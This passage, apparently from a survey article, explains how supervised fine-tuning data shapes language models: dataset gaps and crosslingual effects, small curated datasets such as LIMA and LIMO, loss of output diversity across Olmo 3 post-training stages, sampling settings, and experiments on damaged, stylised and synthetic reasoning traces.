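Training on the thousand English traces raised accuracy in all ten other languages, even though the dataset included none of them. After training on DeepSeek's much larger dataset, scores in Swahili and Telugu were very low. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* attributes this to forgetting, in which long training on two languages overwrote some of what the model knew of others. The two projects trained their models differently, so the comparison isn't a controlled test of dataset size, but it suggests that a gap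 in a large dataset may do more harm than the same gap in a small one, because the model trains for longer without the missing material.

Giving the s1 models more time to reason helped in maths but brought no consistent benefit outside maths and science. It sometimes lowered accuracy on cultural questions, which covered food customs around the world and everyday situations in Indonesia.

A dataset can also leave out a whole type of behaviour. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four small models that normally write a reasoning trace before answering. They used chemistry questions whose responses contained an explanation and an answer but no separate trace. Many datasets that companies use to adapt models have this form. The researchers then measured how often each model still wrote a complete, non-empty trace.

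On chemistry questions, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped writing valid traces entirely, but their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%, so someone who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. The effect also spread to maths. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B answered 80% of problems correctly but wrote a valid trace for only 60%. It was right on 98% of the problems with a valid trace, which implies an accuracy of only about 53% on the rest. The model may have skipped the trace more often on hard problems, so the missing traces may not account for the whole difference.

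When training data lacks reasoning traces, the SFT loss rewards the model for imitating their absence, either by leaving an empty space where the trace should be or by going straight to the answer, depending on the data's format. The choice of format mattered a great deal for some models. Llama-R1-8B kept valid traces on 71% of chemistry questions with the empty space and on none without it, while Qwen3-8B did better on GSM8K without the space.

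Twist and colleagues prevented much of the collapse by excluding the empty space from the loss, so the model was no longer rewarded for it. Adding traces from GPT-5 mini worked even better for Llama-R1-8B, which then produced a trace in nearly every response. But the same remedy left Olmo-3-7B with valid traces on only 22% of GSM8K problems. The main experiments used one dataset and models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, though a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also showed the collapse. Twist and colleagues measured whether a trace was present, not whether its reasoning was sound.

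### Strong results from small datasets

Several results suggest that narrow datasets can be enough. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on LIMA's 1,000 examples. Crowdworkers preferred its responses to those of the same model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, and rated them at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

LIMO took this further in mathematics. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems, removed those that existing models could solve reliably, and kept 817. Training on these raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 16.5% to 57.1% on the 2024 AIME. (Muennighoff and colleagues measured 26.7% for the same starting model, so scores from different papers aren't directly comparable.) The LIMO model improved on all ten benchmarks, including four in Chinese, although it was trained on no Chinese problems. It averaged 72.8%, compared with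 58.3% for the same starting model trained on the 114,000 examples in the early OpenThoughts dataset. The OpenThoughts-trained model scored lower than the original model on four of the ten benchmarks, though on one by only 0.1 points.

Harada and colleagues also found no consistent advantage in using 20,000 examples instead of 1,000. They drew their samples at random from existing datasets, so the result is harder to attribute to one carefully chosen set.

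*OpenThoughts* compared taking questions from a few sources with taking them from many. It ranked sources by how well each worked alone, then built datasets of 31,600 questions from the best one, two, four, eight or sixteen. For code questions, the average score across eight tests was 39.9% with one source, 41.3% with two and 36.4% with sixteen. One or two sources also worked best for maths and science.

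The comparison doesn't isolate diversity, because each additional source was weaker than the ones before it. The result is still useful to developers, who often face the same trade-off when choosing among real datasets. But it shows only that variety was not worth a loss of quality on these tests, and variety may still have value. The tests covered only maths, code and science, and the developers limited their conclusion about question diversity to the benchmarks they had used.

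LIMA's experiments suggest that varied prompts help. Zhou and colleagues compared training on 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange, where the questions vary widely, with training on 2,000 from wikiHow, where nearly every prompt begins with "How to". The Stack Exchange examples produced a clearly better model, though the two sites also differ in other ways. LIMA's dataset also contained no multi-turn conversations. The model could already hold such conversations to some extent, but adding just 30 example dialogues made it much better at them.

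### Drawing out abilities and adding new ones

The usual way to reconcile these findings is to suppose that a small dataset can draw out abilities a model acquired in pretraining but cannot supply missing ones. Zhou and colleagues proposed an early version, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with people. Muennighoff and colleagues suggested that their thousand examples merely activate an existing ability to reason. On this view, gaps in a dataset matter mainly where the base model is weak.

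The language results fit this explanation. The s1 models reasoned mostly in English about phrases they quoted from the foreign-language question, so they relied on their existing understanding of that language. Like the original Qwen model, they were weakest in Swahili and Telugu.

Ye and colleagues tested the role of pretraining more directly. They trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on the same 817 examples. The newer model, Qwen2.5, had been pretrained on more and better maths and code. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 16.5% to 57.1%, a gain of about 40 points. The older Qwen1.5 reached 10.0%, so it cannot have gained more than 10 points. This is good evidence that the success of a small dataset depends on a strong starting model, although the two models also differed in their earlier post-training.

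The claim that small datasets cannot supply missing abilities has weaker support. Testing it would require comparing small and large datasets that try to teach an ability the base model clearly lacks. Ye and colleagues did not report whether 100,000 examples would have helped Qwen1.5 more than 817 did. In *OpenThoughts*, a 7-billion-parameter model's scores kept rising as the dataset grew from 316 to 31,600 examples, but the additional examples might have either taught new skills or drawn out existing ones more reliably.

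It is also hard to show that a model lacks an ability. When Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the Gemini traces in s1K with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and kept the same questions, the model's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. A different set of a thousand traces was enough for the model to solve many of the problems it had missed, so the first score alone did not show that it lacked the knowledge to solve them.

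## How fine-tuning turns patterns in the data into habits of the model

If a dataset's writers do something in a third of their responses, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) should teach the model to do it in about a third of its own. In practice, fine-tuned models usually give much less varied responses than their base models, and researchers disagree about how much of this is due to the data.

### Copying the frequencies in the data

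Suppose that the reasoning traces for a certain kind of problem open with one of three methods. Method A opens 60% of the traces, B 30% and C 10%, and nothing in a problem indicates which method the writer will choose. The average loss for this choice is

$$-\sum_m q(m)\log p(m) = -\sum_m q(m)\log q(m) + \sum_m q(m)\log\frac{q(m)}{p(m)}$$

Here $q(m)$ is the share of traces that open with method $m$, and $p(m)$ is the probability the model gives that method. The first sum on the right depends only on the data, so training can't change it. The second sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when $p(m)$ equals $q(m)$ for every method. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives A 60%, B 30% and C 10%.

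A model that copies these shares has an average loss of 0.90. One that gives A 90%, B 8% and C 2% has an average loss of 1.21, because its loss is high whenever a trace opens with B or C. Minimising the loss therefore does not push the model to use the most common method more often than it appears in the data. The loss is also the same whether A is the best method, the favourite of one prolific annotator or a quirk of the teacher model.

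Users rarely see these probabilities unaltered. When a model responds, software picks each token at random, usually after adjusting the probabilities with a setting called temperature, $\tau$:

$$p_\tau(m) = \frac{p(m)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{m'} p(m')^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are. Lower temperatures favour the likelier options, and greedy decoding always picks the likeliest one. For an ideal student, the three methods would appear in these proportions:

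| Method | Share of the data | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.6 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 73% | 100% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 23% | 0% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 4% | 0% |

Another common setting, top-p, discards the least likely tokens. With a top-p of 0.95, the software keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. At temperature 0.6, A and B together have 96%, so the software discards method C, leaving A with 76% and B with 24%. As a result, a model can fail to ever use a minority method that it has learned well.

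In the example, a single token determines the method, but in a real trace the choice may depend on many tokens, and the software sharpens the probabilities at each one.

### Rare patterns and forgotten ones

Real students also fall short of the ideal. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) proposes two causes. One is that a model fine-tuned on a small dataset fits the dominant patterns and gives rare ones too little probability. In the example, it might give method C 3% instead of 10%.

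The other cause is forgetting, in which fine-tuning erodes what the model learned in pretraining. Suppose the base model solved a tenth of these problems by a fourth method, D, which none of the demonstrations use. Probabilities must add up to 1, so each training step that makes A, B or C more likely takes probability from something else. The loss is lowest when the model matches the data exactly, which leaves D with no probability.

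Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a general-purpose instruction dataset, to see how much variety the models lost. They scored the overlap in words and phrases between a model's responses to the same prompt on a scale from 0 to 100. For a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, the overlap rose from 11.4 to 22.5 on short stories and from 12.7 to 44.5 on short instructions. The quality of the stories, as rated by a language model, also rose from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 5.

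Overlap increased in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. The exception was Qwen-3-8B on short stories. It is a poor test of what SFT does to a base model because it had already gone through post-training and kept producing step-by-step reasoning even when not prompted to.

The evidence for the two causes is less direct than that for the loss of variety. Klypa and Cherednichenko restored some variety with a loss function that gives more weight to poorly predicted tokens, and also with one designed to limit forgetting. But they proved that the second function is equivalent to the ordinary loss computed at an adjusted temperature, so it may help partly by keeping the model's probabilities less extreme, whether or not the model has forgotten anything.

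How the methods are spread across problems also matters. A dataset with one trace per problem may include three methods overall, but a model trained on the same problem several times can reduce its loss by assigning nearly all its probability to the one method shown for that problem.

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) tests this on Olmo-3-7B, using modes of reasoning such as writing code or working in ordinary language. When the modes varied across problems but each problem came with only one, the model concentrated on a few of them as training went on. It kept much more of the variety when each problem came with several modes.

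### The chat template as a cue

Developers wrap each demonstration for a chat model in a template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The template hardly varies, so a model could come to associate it with the habits of the fine-tuning data. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Price of Format* by giving five fine-tuned models the same requests with the usual template and as plain text. The nine tasks included answering questions, completing stories and recommending books.

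Plain text gave more varied responses than the template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. In one demonstration, the researchers asked for a random news item 1,024 times. With the template, the headlines were overwhelmingly about science, while plain text also produced headlines about sport, health and politics. Raising the temperature increased variety in both conditions, but by less with the template.

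The exact markers seem to affect the variety of responses less than the dialogue layout does. When Yun and colleagues replaced the markers with meaningless ones, variety improved only modestly. Plain-text labels for the user and the assistant helped more but still left responses less varied than using no labels. Choosing at random among several chat templates made little difference, perhaps because all of them present the text as a conversation.

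More varied responses are not necessarily better. The measure of variety for most tasks is the average distance in meaning between responses, which also rises when some of them are off topic. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the template and removed the template only when they used the model. GSM8K accuracy fell from 39.4% to 23.9%, and the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 30.9% to 16.5%. The programming score rose from 16.5% to 30.5%.

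A version of the same model trained without any template gave more varied responses than the templated model on eight of the nine tasks, and scored 43.6% on GSM8K and 31.4% on IFEval. So most of the drop in these two scores came from the mismatch between training and use. This result comes from one small model, and the untemplated version scored lower than the templated one on programming, at 12.8%.

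### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Few developers release enough of their work for others to trace a loss of variety to a particular stage of training. But the developers of Olmo 3 published its data and checkpoints, the saved versions of the model after each stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used them for the most detailed comparison of this kind, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They tested 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each, covering the base model and three branches trained from it.

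The Think branch learned to reason before answering. Its SFT data contained about 2.3 million demonstrations from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and SFT was followed by DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct branch, which answers directly, went through the same three kinds of training on different data. Its SFT set had about 2.2 million demonstrations from several sources, including three GPT models, with the reasoning traces removed. The six RL-Zero models were trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone, using rewards for maths, code, instruction-following or a mixture.

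The 15 tasks covered summarising, programming, reasoning, following instructions, writing stories and answering questions on which people's values differ. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt, with up to 500 prompts for most tasks. They removed the reasoning traces and measured how much the final answers differed in meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

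| Branch | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think branch's loss of diversity happened at SFT, where its diversity fell by between 45% on IFEval and 80% on XSum, a news summarising task. The Instruct branch was more diverse after SFT but lost more at DPO, where its diversity fell by a further 63 points on a test of predicting a program's output. On GSM8K, DPO raised Instruct's diversity by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37.

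By the end, the 16 responses to a prompt contained the equivalent of about 1.8 distinct answers, compared with 3.4 for the base model. On GSM8K, Think fell to 1.3. Story writing started with the most variety, 6.9 distinct versions per prompt, and fell to 2.6 in both branches. A language model judge preferred the final models' stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons, so readers would probably get better but more similar stories.

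Diversity fell more in meaning than in vocabulary. For Think's stories, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Judged only by counts of repeated phrases, the stories would have seemed more diverse after fine-tuning.

Think also lost 78% of its diversity on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values. Its answers to the same prompt still contradicted each other about as often as they agreed, according to a classifier. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected a range of viewpoints or inconsistency.

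All the models used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, the settings that eliminate method C in the earlier example. Low temperature can't explain the gap between the base model and Think-SFT, because both had the same settings. Karouzos and colleagues also found that the base model's diversity was only 11% lower with these settings than with the ones recommended for it, which include a temperature of 1. They did not run the same check on the fine-tuned models, which may be capable of answers that seldom appear at 0.6.

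### Fewer errors or fewer ideas

Some of the variety lost in fine-tuning was of no use to users. If a base model gives ten different wrong answers to a sum and training removes them, its outputs become more alike and more useful. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that such quality control, together with longer answers, explains most of the apparent decline in variety on open-ended questions.

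One study compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 controversial questions, such as whether dinosaurs were on Noah's ark, and 50 requests for advice or opinions. On the controversial questions, the chat model's responses were about twice as similar to each other as the base model's. They averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model, and GPT-4 rated them far more helpful. When a base response to an advice or opinion question contained something the chat response left out, the base response was usually poor.

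The base model mostly answered the controversial questions with yes or no, while the chat model usually presented both sides. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, where different views appear in different responses, to Overton pluralism, where several appear in the same response. A reader may well learn more from the longer answer, but everyone who asks would get much the same overview, which matters if the purpose is to generate many independent ideas. The evidence comes mainly from one 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, and it relies on GPT-4's judgements of what was missing and what was helpful.

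Karouzos and colleagues looked for the same effect in tasks where software can check the answers. For each model, they measured diversity among all 16 responses and among only the correct ones. On GSM8K, diversity fell by 0.121 among all responses (from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model) and by 0.085 among correct ones (from 0.135 to 0.050). On this calculation, about 70% of the loss came from correct answers becoming less varied, and the rest came from the disappearance of varied mistakes.

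The paper reports that 83% of the loss persisted among correct answers on IFEval, 57% to 64% in mathematics and under 10% on HumanEval, a programming test. The scores it lists for the final models imply somewhat higher shares of over 90% on IFEval and roughly 60% to 71% in mathematics. For MBPP, another programming test, the paper reports 38%, but the listed scores give 62% to 65%. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the difference between HumanEval and IFEval is large enough to hold despite this uncertainty.

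In programming, too, much depends on the measure. Karouzos and colleagues compared the structure of correct programs, ignoring their wording. Structural diversity fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for Think on MBPP, but only from 0.59 to 0.53 on HumanEval. The base model solves fewer problems than Think, so the two sets of correct programs come from partly different problems, which complicates the comparison.

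Lake and colleagues are therefore right about part of the loss, though how large a part varies by task. But the split doesn't test their claim about long answers, because it covers only tasks with a checkable result. Whether a balanced summary of several opinions makes up for the missing variety depends on what people want from the model.

### Why voting stops helping

A popular way to improve accuracy is to ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer. This works when wrong answers vary and correct ones agree. On GSM8K, voting over 16 responses raised the base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%, but raised the Think model's by only 0.4 points, to 93.4%. The RL-Zero models gained 22 to 26 points.

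Think had little left to gain from voting, since no model found a correct answer to more than 97% of the problems in 16 attempts. A comparison between equally accurate models is fairer. Think with its reasoning switched off and the RL-Zero model trained on maths each solved about 49% of MATH algebra problems. Voting added 7 points for Think and 15 for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were about twice as diverse. The two models differ in other ways, but the pattern held across the maths tasks.

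Lost variety also limits the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. On HumanEval, Think solved 87.7% of problems in one attempt, and Instruct solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts, Instruct solved more, at 98.2% compared with 95.7% for Think.

On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, majority voting lowered accuracy for every model. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to models converging on the misconception. But the base model's accuracy also dropped, from 10.0% to 8.6%, even though its answers were nearly five times as diverse as Think's on this test. A majority vote fails whenever the most common answer is wrong, even if the answers are varied.

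### Hiding the reasoning

Think's answers might resemble one another because it always writes out its reasoning first. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning trace before the response, which made the model answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and by 32 on HumanEval, but in most tasks diversity stayed about the same or fell slightly. On GSM8K, diversity was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without, compared with 0.172 for the base model.

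This makes sense because SFT changes the same parameters that produce both the trace and the answer. Leaving out the trace in one response doesn't undo those changes. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the collapse lies in the learned weights and that users can't reverse it by switching to direct answers.

Their scores show that diversity roughly doubled on the three summarising tasks without the reasoning, an exception to their broader claim that it did not recover on any task. For summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the share of summaries that a judge preferred to a human-written reference dropped from 38.2% to 12.5%, so the new variety may consist largely of worse summaries.

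An empty trace also differs from the demonstrations Think was trained on, which had full traces. The experiment shows that direct answering doesn't restore the base model's variety, but it can't show how diverse Think would have been if it had been trained on the same answers without traces.

### How far the data explains the collapse

Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's sharp early loss to its two teachers, and Instruct's smaller loss to its wider range of sources. The comparison only partly supports this, because Instruct began its SFT from the Think model that had already completed SFT. Its diversity then rose from 38% to 62% of the base level.

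The rise gives some support to the view that broad data helps, since further training on demonstrations restored variety instead of reducing it. But the new data also had no reasoning traces and included examples of calling software functions, as well as coming from more sources. Any of these differences might have helped, and so might retraining a model that had already narrowed. Nobody trained the base model directly on the Instruct data, so the effect of that data on a fresh model is unknown.

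The branches also finished close together, at 38% and 34%. Think ended slightly more diverse than Instruct on 11 of the 15 tasks, despite having fewer teachers. Karouzos and colleagues accept that the data influenced when and how abruptly the models narrowed, but not where they ended up. Varied demonstrations therefore don't guarantee a varied final model when preference tuning follows SFT.

RL-Zero skipped SFT and preserved variety, but it also changed the model much less. The RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, close to the base model's 56% and well below Think's 93%. Judges liked their stories about as much as the base model's. Much of the preserved variety may therefore reflect how little the models had learned. Reinforcement learning on top of SFT can also reduce variety, as it did for Instruct on GSM8K.

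Results from other models suggest that each stage can contribute to the loss of diversity. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, an early stage-by-stage study (2024), found that SFT and reward-based training affect different kinds of diversity. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) uses a different measure to follow OLMo-2-7B through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and reports a significant fall in diversity at all three stages. Think's small recovery during reinforcement learning may therefore be specific to a model that had already lost so much diversity.

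A more basic limitation is that Karouzos and colleagues compared final answers, and two responses can both end with "9 rolls remain" after completely different reasoning. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) instead counts distinct reasoning paths. It finds that SFT increased the number of correct paths, while reinforcement learning reduced the number of both correct and incorrect ones. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that several other studies support the same view.

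Both findings can be true. A student may learn solution methods from its teacher that the base model never used, and still present its conclusions more uniformly. In the earlier example, SFT could add method A while removing method D. But the two studies used different models and tasks, so they can't show whether this happens within a single model.

Experiments that vary the data provide a better test. The comparison of modes of reasoning in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* is good evidence that the arrangement of the data can cause narrowing. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) kept the number of traces fixed and varied the number of teachers from one to five. Several teachers did better than one in all 56 comparisons, but each additional teacher was a different model, so which models were used may explain some of the benefit. The study measured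 success after reinforcement learning, which is related to variety but not the same thing.

The training method can override the diversity of the data. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) examines a procedure in which a model learns from a version of itself that has access to demonstrations. Across sets of demonstrations ranging from very similar to very diverse, the trained models performed well, but their responses varied little in meaning. The procedure differs from ordinary SFT, but the result shows that diverse demonstrations don't ensure diverse responses if the training procedure itself favours a few of them.

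The Olmo 3 study shows convincingly that post-training reduced variety and that the timing differed between branches. It gives weaker evidence that the number of teachers was the reason.

### Habits that come from pretraining

A habit that appears after fine-tuning may not come from the demonstrations. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. One example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. The researchers asked a model how much of a budget to allocate, with or without first asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. If mentioning 74% raised the answer, they counted this as anchoring.

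They swapped the fine-tuning data between two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They trained each model on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and separately on a sample of 350,000 examples from FLAN. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. They then scored every resulting model on 32 biases and checked whether the scores were more similar between models that shared pretraining or between those that shared fine-tuning data.

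Pretraining affected the models' biases more than the fine-tuning data did. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which is 1 when groups are perfectly separate and about 0 when they overlap. Grouping the models by pretraining gave 0.104, while grouping them by fine-tuning data gave 0.028, barely above the 0.014 for random groups. Even 0.104 is a low score, so pretraining does not fully determine a model's biases. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations.

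Fine-tuning still changed how strongly some biases showed. One of the 32 is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For invalid arguments, the original OLMo model scored 0.00 before fine-tuning and 0.53 afterwards, on a scale where 1 is the strongest bias. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining creates a latent tendency and fine-tuning affects how strongly it shows. A bias can therefore first become visible during supervised fine-tuning even if the demonstrations did not create it.

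The experiment may underestimate the influence of the data. It used LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. This could make the original tendencies harder to overwrite, although the Llama 2 and Mistral models had gone through full fine-tuning and showed the same pattern. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so the measured effect of "pretraining" includes the effect of architecture.

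Other habits seem to depend much more on the demonstrations. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracks the values that Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models express during post-training, and finds that SFT generally establishes those values and preference tuning rarely changes them afterwards. A demonstration can state an opinion on a contested question outright, but few demonstrations would explicitly teach a model to be swayed by an irrelevant number. If that difference explains the conflicting results, then replacing the demonstrations should do more to change the views a model expresses than to reduce its anchoring.

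## What a model copies from reasoning traces

A student model could learn several things from the reasoning trace for the baker's problem: a fact (6 × 8 = 48), a valid procedure (multiply, then subtract), an order in which each step uses the one before it, and a style, such as writing "Check:" before testing the result. The loss rewards the student for reproducing all of these. To find out which ones improve reasoning, researchers have damaged traces in controlled ways and trained models on them.

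### Damaged content and damaged order

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct maths traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model. They then repeated the training with altered traces. Some alterations changed the content of individual steps, such as replacing digits with random ones or removing sentences containing words like "wait" and "but". Others changed the sequence of steps. A Llama model split each trace into steps, which the researchers shuffled, deleted or replaced with steps from other problems. They left the short solution at the end of each response unchanged.

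The table shows average accuracy on four maths tests.

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.2% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| All reasoning keywords removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted | 49.5% |
| All steps taken from other problems | 44.5% |

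The paper gives the original model's average as 56.7%, but the four scores it lists average 54.2%. One of the tests, the 2024 AIME, has only 30 problems, so a single problem moves the average by 0.8 points and small differences mean little.

Shuffling the steps removed most of the benefit of training, while wrong answers and missing keywords removed much less. Models trained on shuffled steps, or on steps from other problems, learned the phrases used in reasoning without the connections between steps that make those phrases useful. The models trained on shuffled traces still wrote long responses full of reasoning keywords, and more than 92% of their responses began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Models trained on steps from other problems announced a "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

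The collapse to 2.7% shows that content can't be irrelevant, although Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and content has little effect. If 70% of digits are replaced with random ones, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time, because 30% of the digits are untouched and a tenth of the replacements happen to be right. Each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time, so a model that copies these frequencies still gives the correct digit the highest probability. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and the traces contain no information about arithmetic. This could explain why the damage is so sudden, although the experiment didn't test it. If so, the student can learn from very noisy content, which is a weaker claim than that content doesn't matter.

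The student doesn't need every step, either. Deleting a third of the steps lowered the average in Li and colleagues' experiment from 66.3% to 62.3%, but Hwang and colleagues found no loss after removing about 20% of the tokens, all from the middle of traces. With an updated version of s1K and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy on three tests rose slightly, from 73.5% to 75.2%, while keeping a random selection of steps lowered it to 70.9%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, removing the middle made almost no difference (63.9% to 64.5%), while random selection lowered the average to 58.2%. A student apparently learns better from traces with one gap in the middle than from traces with many scattered gaps.

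Hwang and colleagues also had Claude compress the traces while preserving their essential content. The larger model scored only 60.1% after training on the compressed versions. They suggest that compression disrupted both the wording and the structure of the reasoning, so this result doesn't separate the effects of the two.

### Imitating a reasoning model's manner

Another approach is to build traces that imitate a reasoning model's style without using one. Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, first analysed about 17,000 successful traces from a reasoning model. They identified four stages: restating the problem, exploring approaches, checking results and combining them into an answer. They also catalogued four kinds of "pivot", phrases that mark a change of direction, such as "Wait", "Let me check" and "What if". About 96% of the traces contained at least three of the four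 kinds.

They then wrote a prompt describing these stages and pivots and gave it to GPT-4o, a model without specialised reasoning training. GPT-4o had up to five attempts at each question, and the researchers kept only traces with correct answers. They compared the resulting 18,000 or so traces with a set of the same size from DeepSeek-R1. They also made two further datasets, one by altering GPT-4o's traces to end in wrong answers and the other by removing the traces from R1's responses, leaving only the answers.

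| Training data | Llama 3B, MATH | Ministral 8B, MATH | Qwen 32B, MATH | Qwen 32B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 52.8% | 76.8% | 16.7% |
| Answers only | 40.6% | 56.2% | 78.8% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o imitations, wrong answers | 48.2% | 62.8% | 80.2% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o imitations, correct answers | 64.2% | 77.0% | 83.4% | 46.7% |
| R1 traces | 68.4% | 78.2% | 89.0% | 53.3% |

The most surprising result is in the AIME column, where GPT-4o scored only 16.7%, even with the special prompt, while the Qwen student trained on its traces scored 46.7%. The student can't simply have copied its teacher's ability, so the traces probably taught it to explore and check at length, and it applied this habit to mathematics it had already learned.

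Training on traces that ended in wrong answers also helped, producing between a third and a half of the improvement that the correct imitations did across the three models and two maths tests. Lippmann and Yang do not claim that style alone improves reasoning, because the altered traces still contained correct reasoning up to the answer. Their comparison also lacked a dataset of GPT-4o's ordinary step-by-step solutions, so some of the benefit may come from training on any worked solution, with or without pivots.

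Lippmann and Yang count the frequency of backtracking as style, while Li and colleagues count backtracking as structure, so the two papers' categories overlap. Together, their results suggest that particular words matter least. A student model can learn to go back and check its work from traces without the word "wait", but not from traces in which the checks no longer follow from the steps before them.

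### Human and synthetic traces

Chandra and colleagues found that a small Gemma model learned more from a larger Gemma's solutions than from human ones. This suggests that correctness is not what matters most, since careful human solutions would then be excellent training data. Their experiments also included synthetic solutions with wrong final answers. In a further test, they had the larger model write thoroughly flawed solutions with invented formulas, and mixed these with its correct-answer solutions in varying proportions.

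| Training data for Gemma-2-2B | Accuracy on MATH | Loss at the start of training |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 17% | 0.86 |
| Synthetic, correct answers | 23% | 0.57 |
| Synthetic, wrong answers | 19% | 0.58 |
| Synthetic, 25% thoroughly flawed | 18% | 0.55 |
| Synthetic, 50% thoroughly flawed | 14% | 0.59 |
| Synthetic, 75% thoroughly flawed | 12% | 0.58 |
| Synthetic, 100% thoroughly flawed | 8% | 0.59 |

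On this test, the advantage of wrong-answer solutions over human ones is only ten problems out of 500. The evidence from GSM8K is stronger. Gemma scored 29% after training on human solutions, 38% after synthetic ones with correct answers and 40% after synthetic ones with wrong answers. The gap was larger for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which scored 39%, 58% and 59%. Each GSM8K dataset had only 594 examples, because the larger Gemma rarely got these problems wrong.

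Gemma gained surprisingly little from fine-tuning on the human solutions. It scored 17% on MATH, the same as the base model with four worked examples in its prompt. All the fine-tuning figures are somewhat inflated because they are the highest test scores each model reached during training.

Traces with wrong answers can help because a wrong answer is only weak evidence that the steps before it are bad. Chandra and colleagues read ten solutions in which the larger Gemma reached a wrong answer, and judged that six had only minor problems. They also judged four of ten solutions with correct answers to be fundamentally flawed. One of these counted the same combinations of courses more than once and reached the right total by chance.

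Correctness mattered more in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Students trained on correct solutions solved 34% to 38% of the puzzles, compared with 16% to 21% for those trained on wrong ones. A Countdown solution needs an exact sequence of operations, so students may be able to reuse less of a nearly correct one.

Chandra and colleagues tested whether the wording of human solutions was part of the problem by having the larger Gemma paraphrase them, with instructions to preserve correctness and add no new details. The paraphrases raised the small model's score on MATH from 17% to 20%, and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma's from 30% to 37%, higher than the 34% it reached with synthetic solutions that had correct answers. All three models tested also did better at Python programming with paraphrases than with the original human solutions.

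### Closeness to the student's own writing

Chandra and colleagues attribute these results partly to how close the text is to the student's own distribution, meaning how much probability the student already assigns to it. An unfamiliar phrasing, like "Six" at the start of the baker's solution, has a high loss even if the mathematics is routine. Familiar phrasing should leave more of the training signal for the reasoning.

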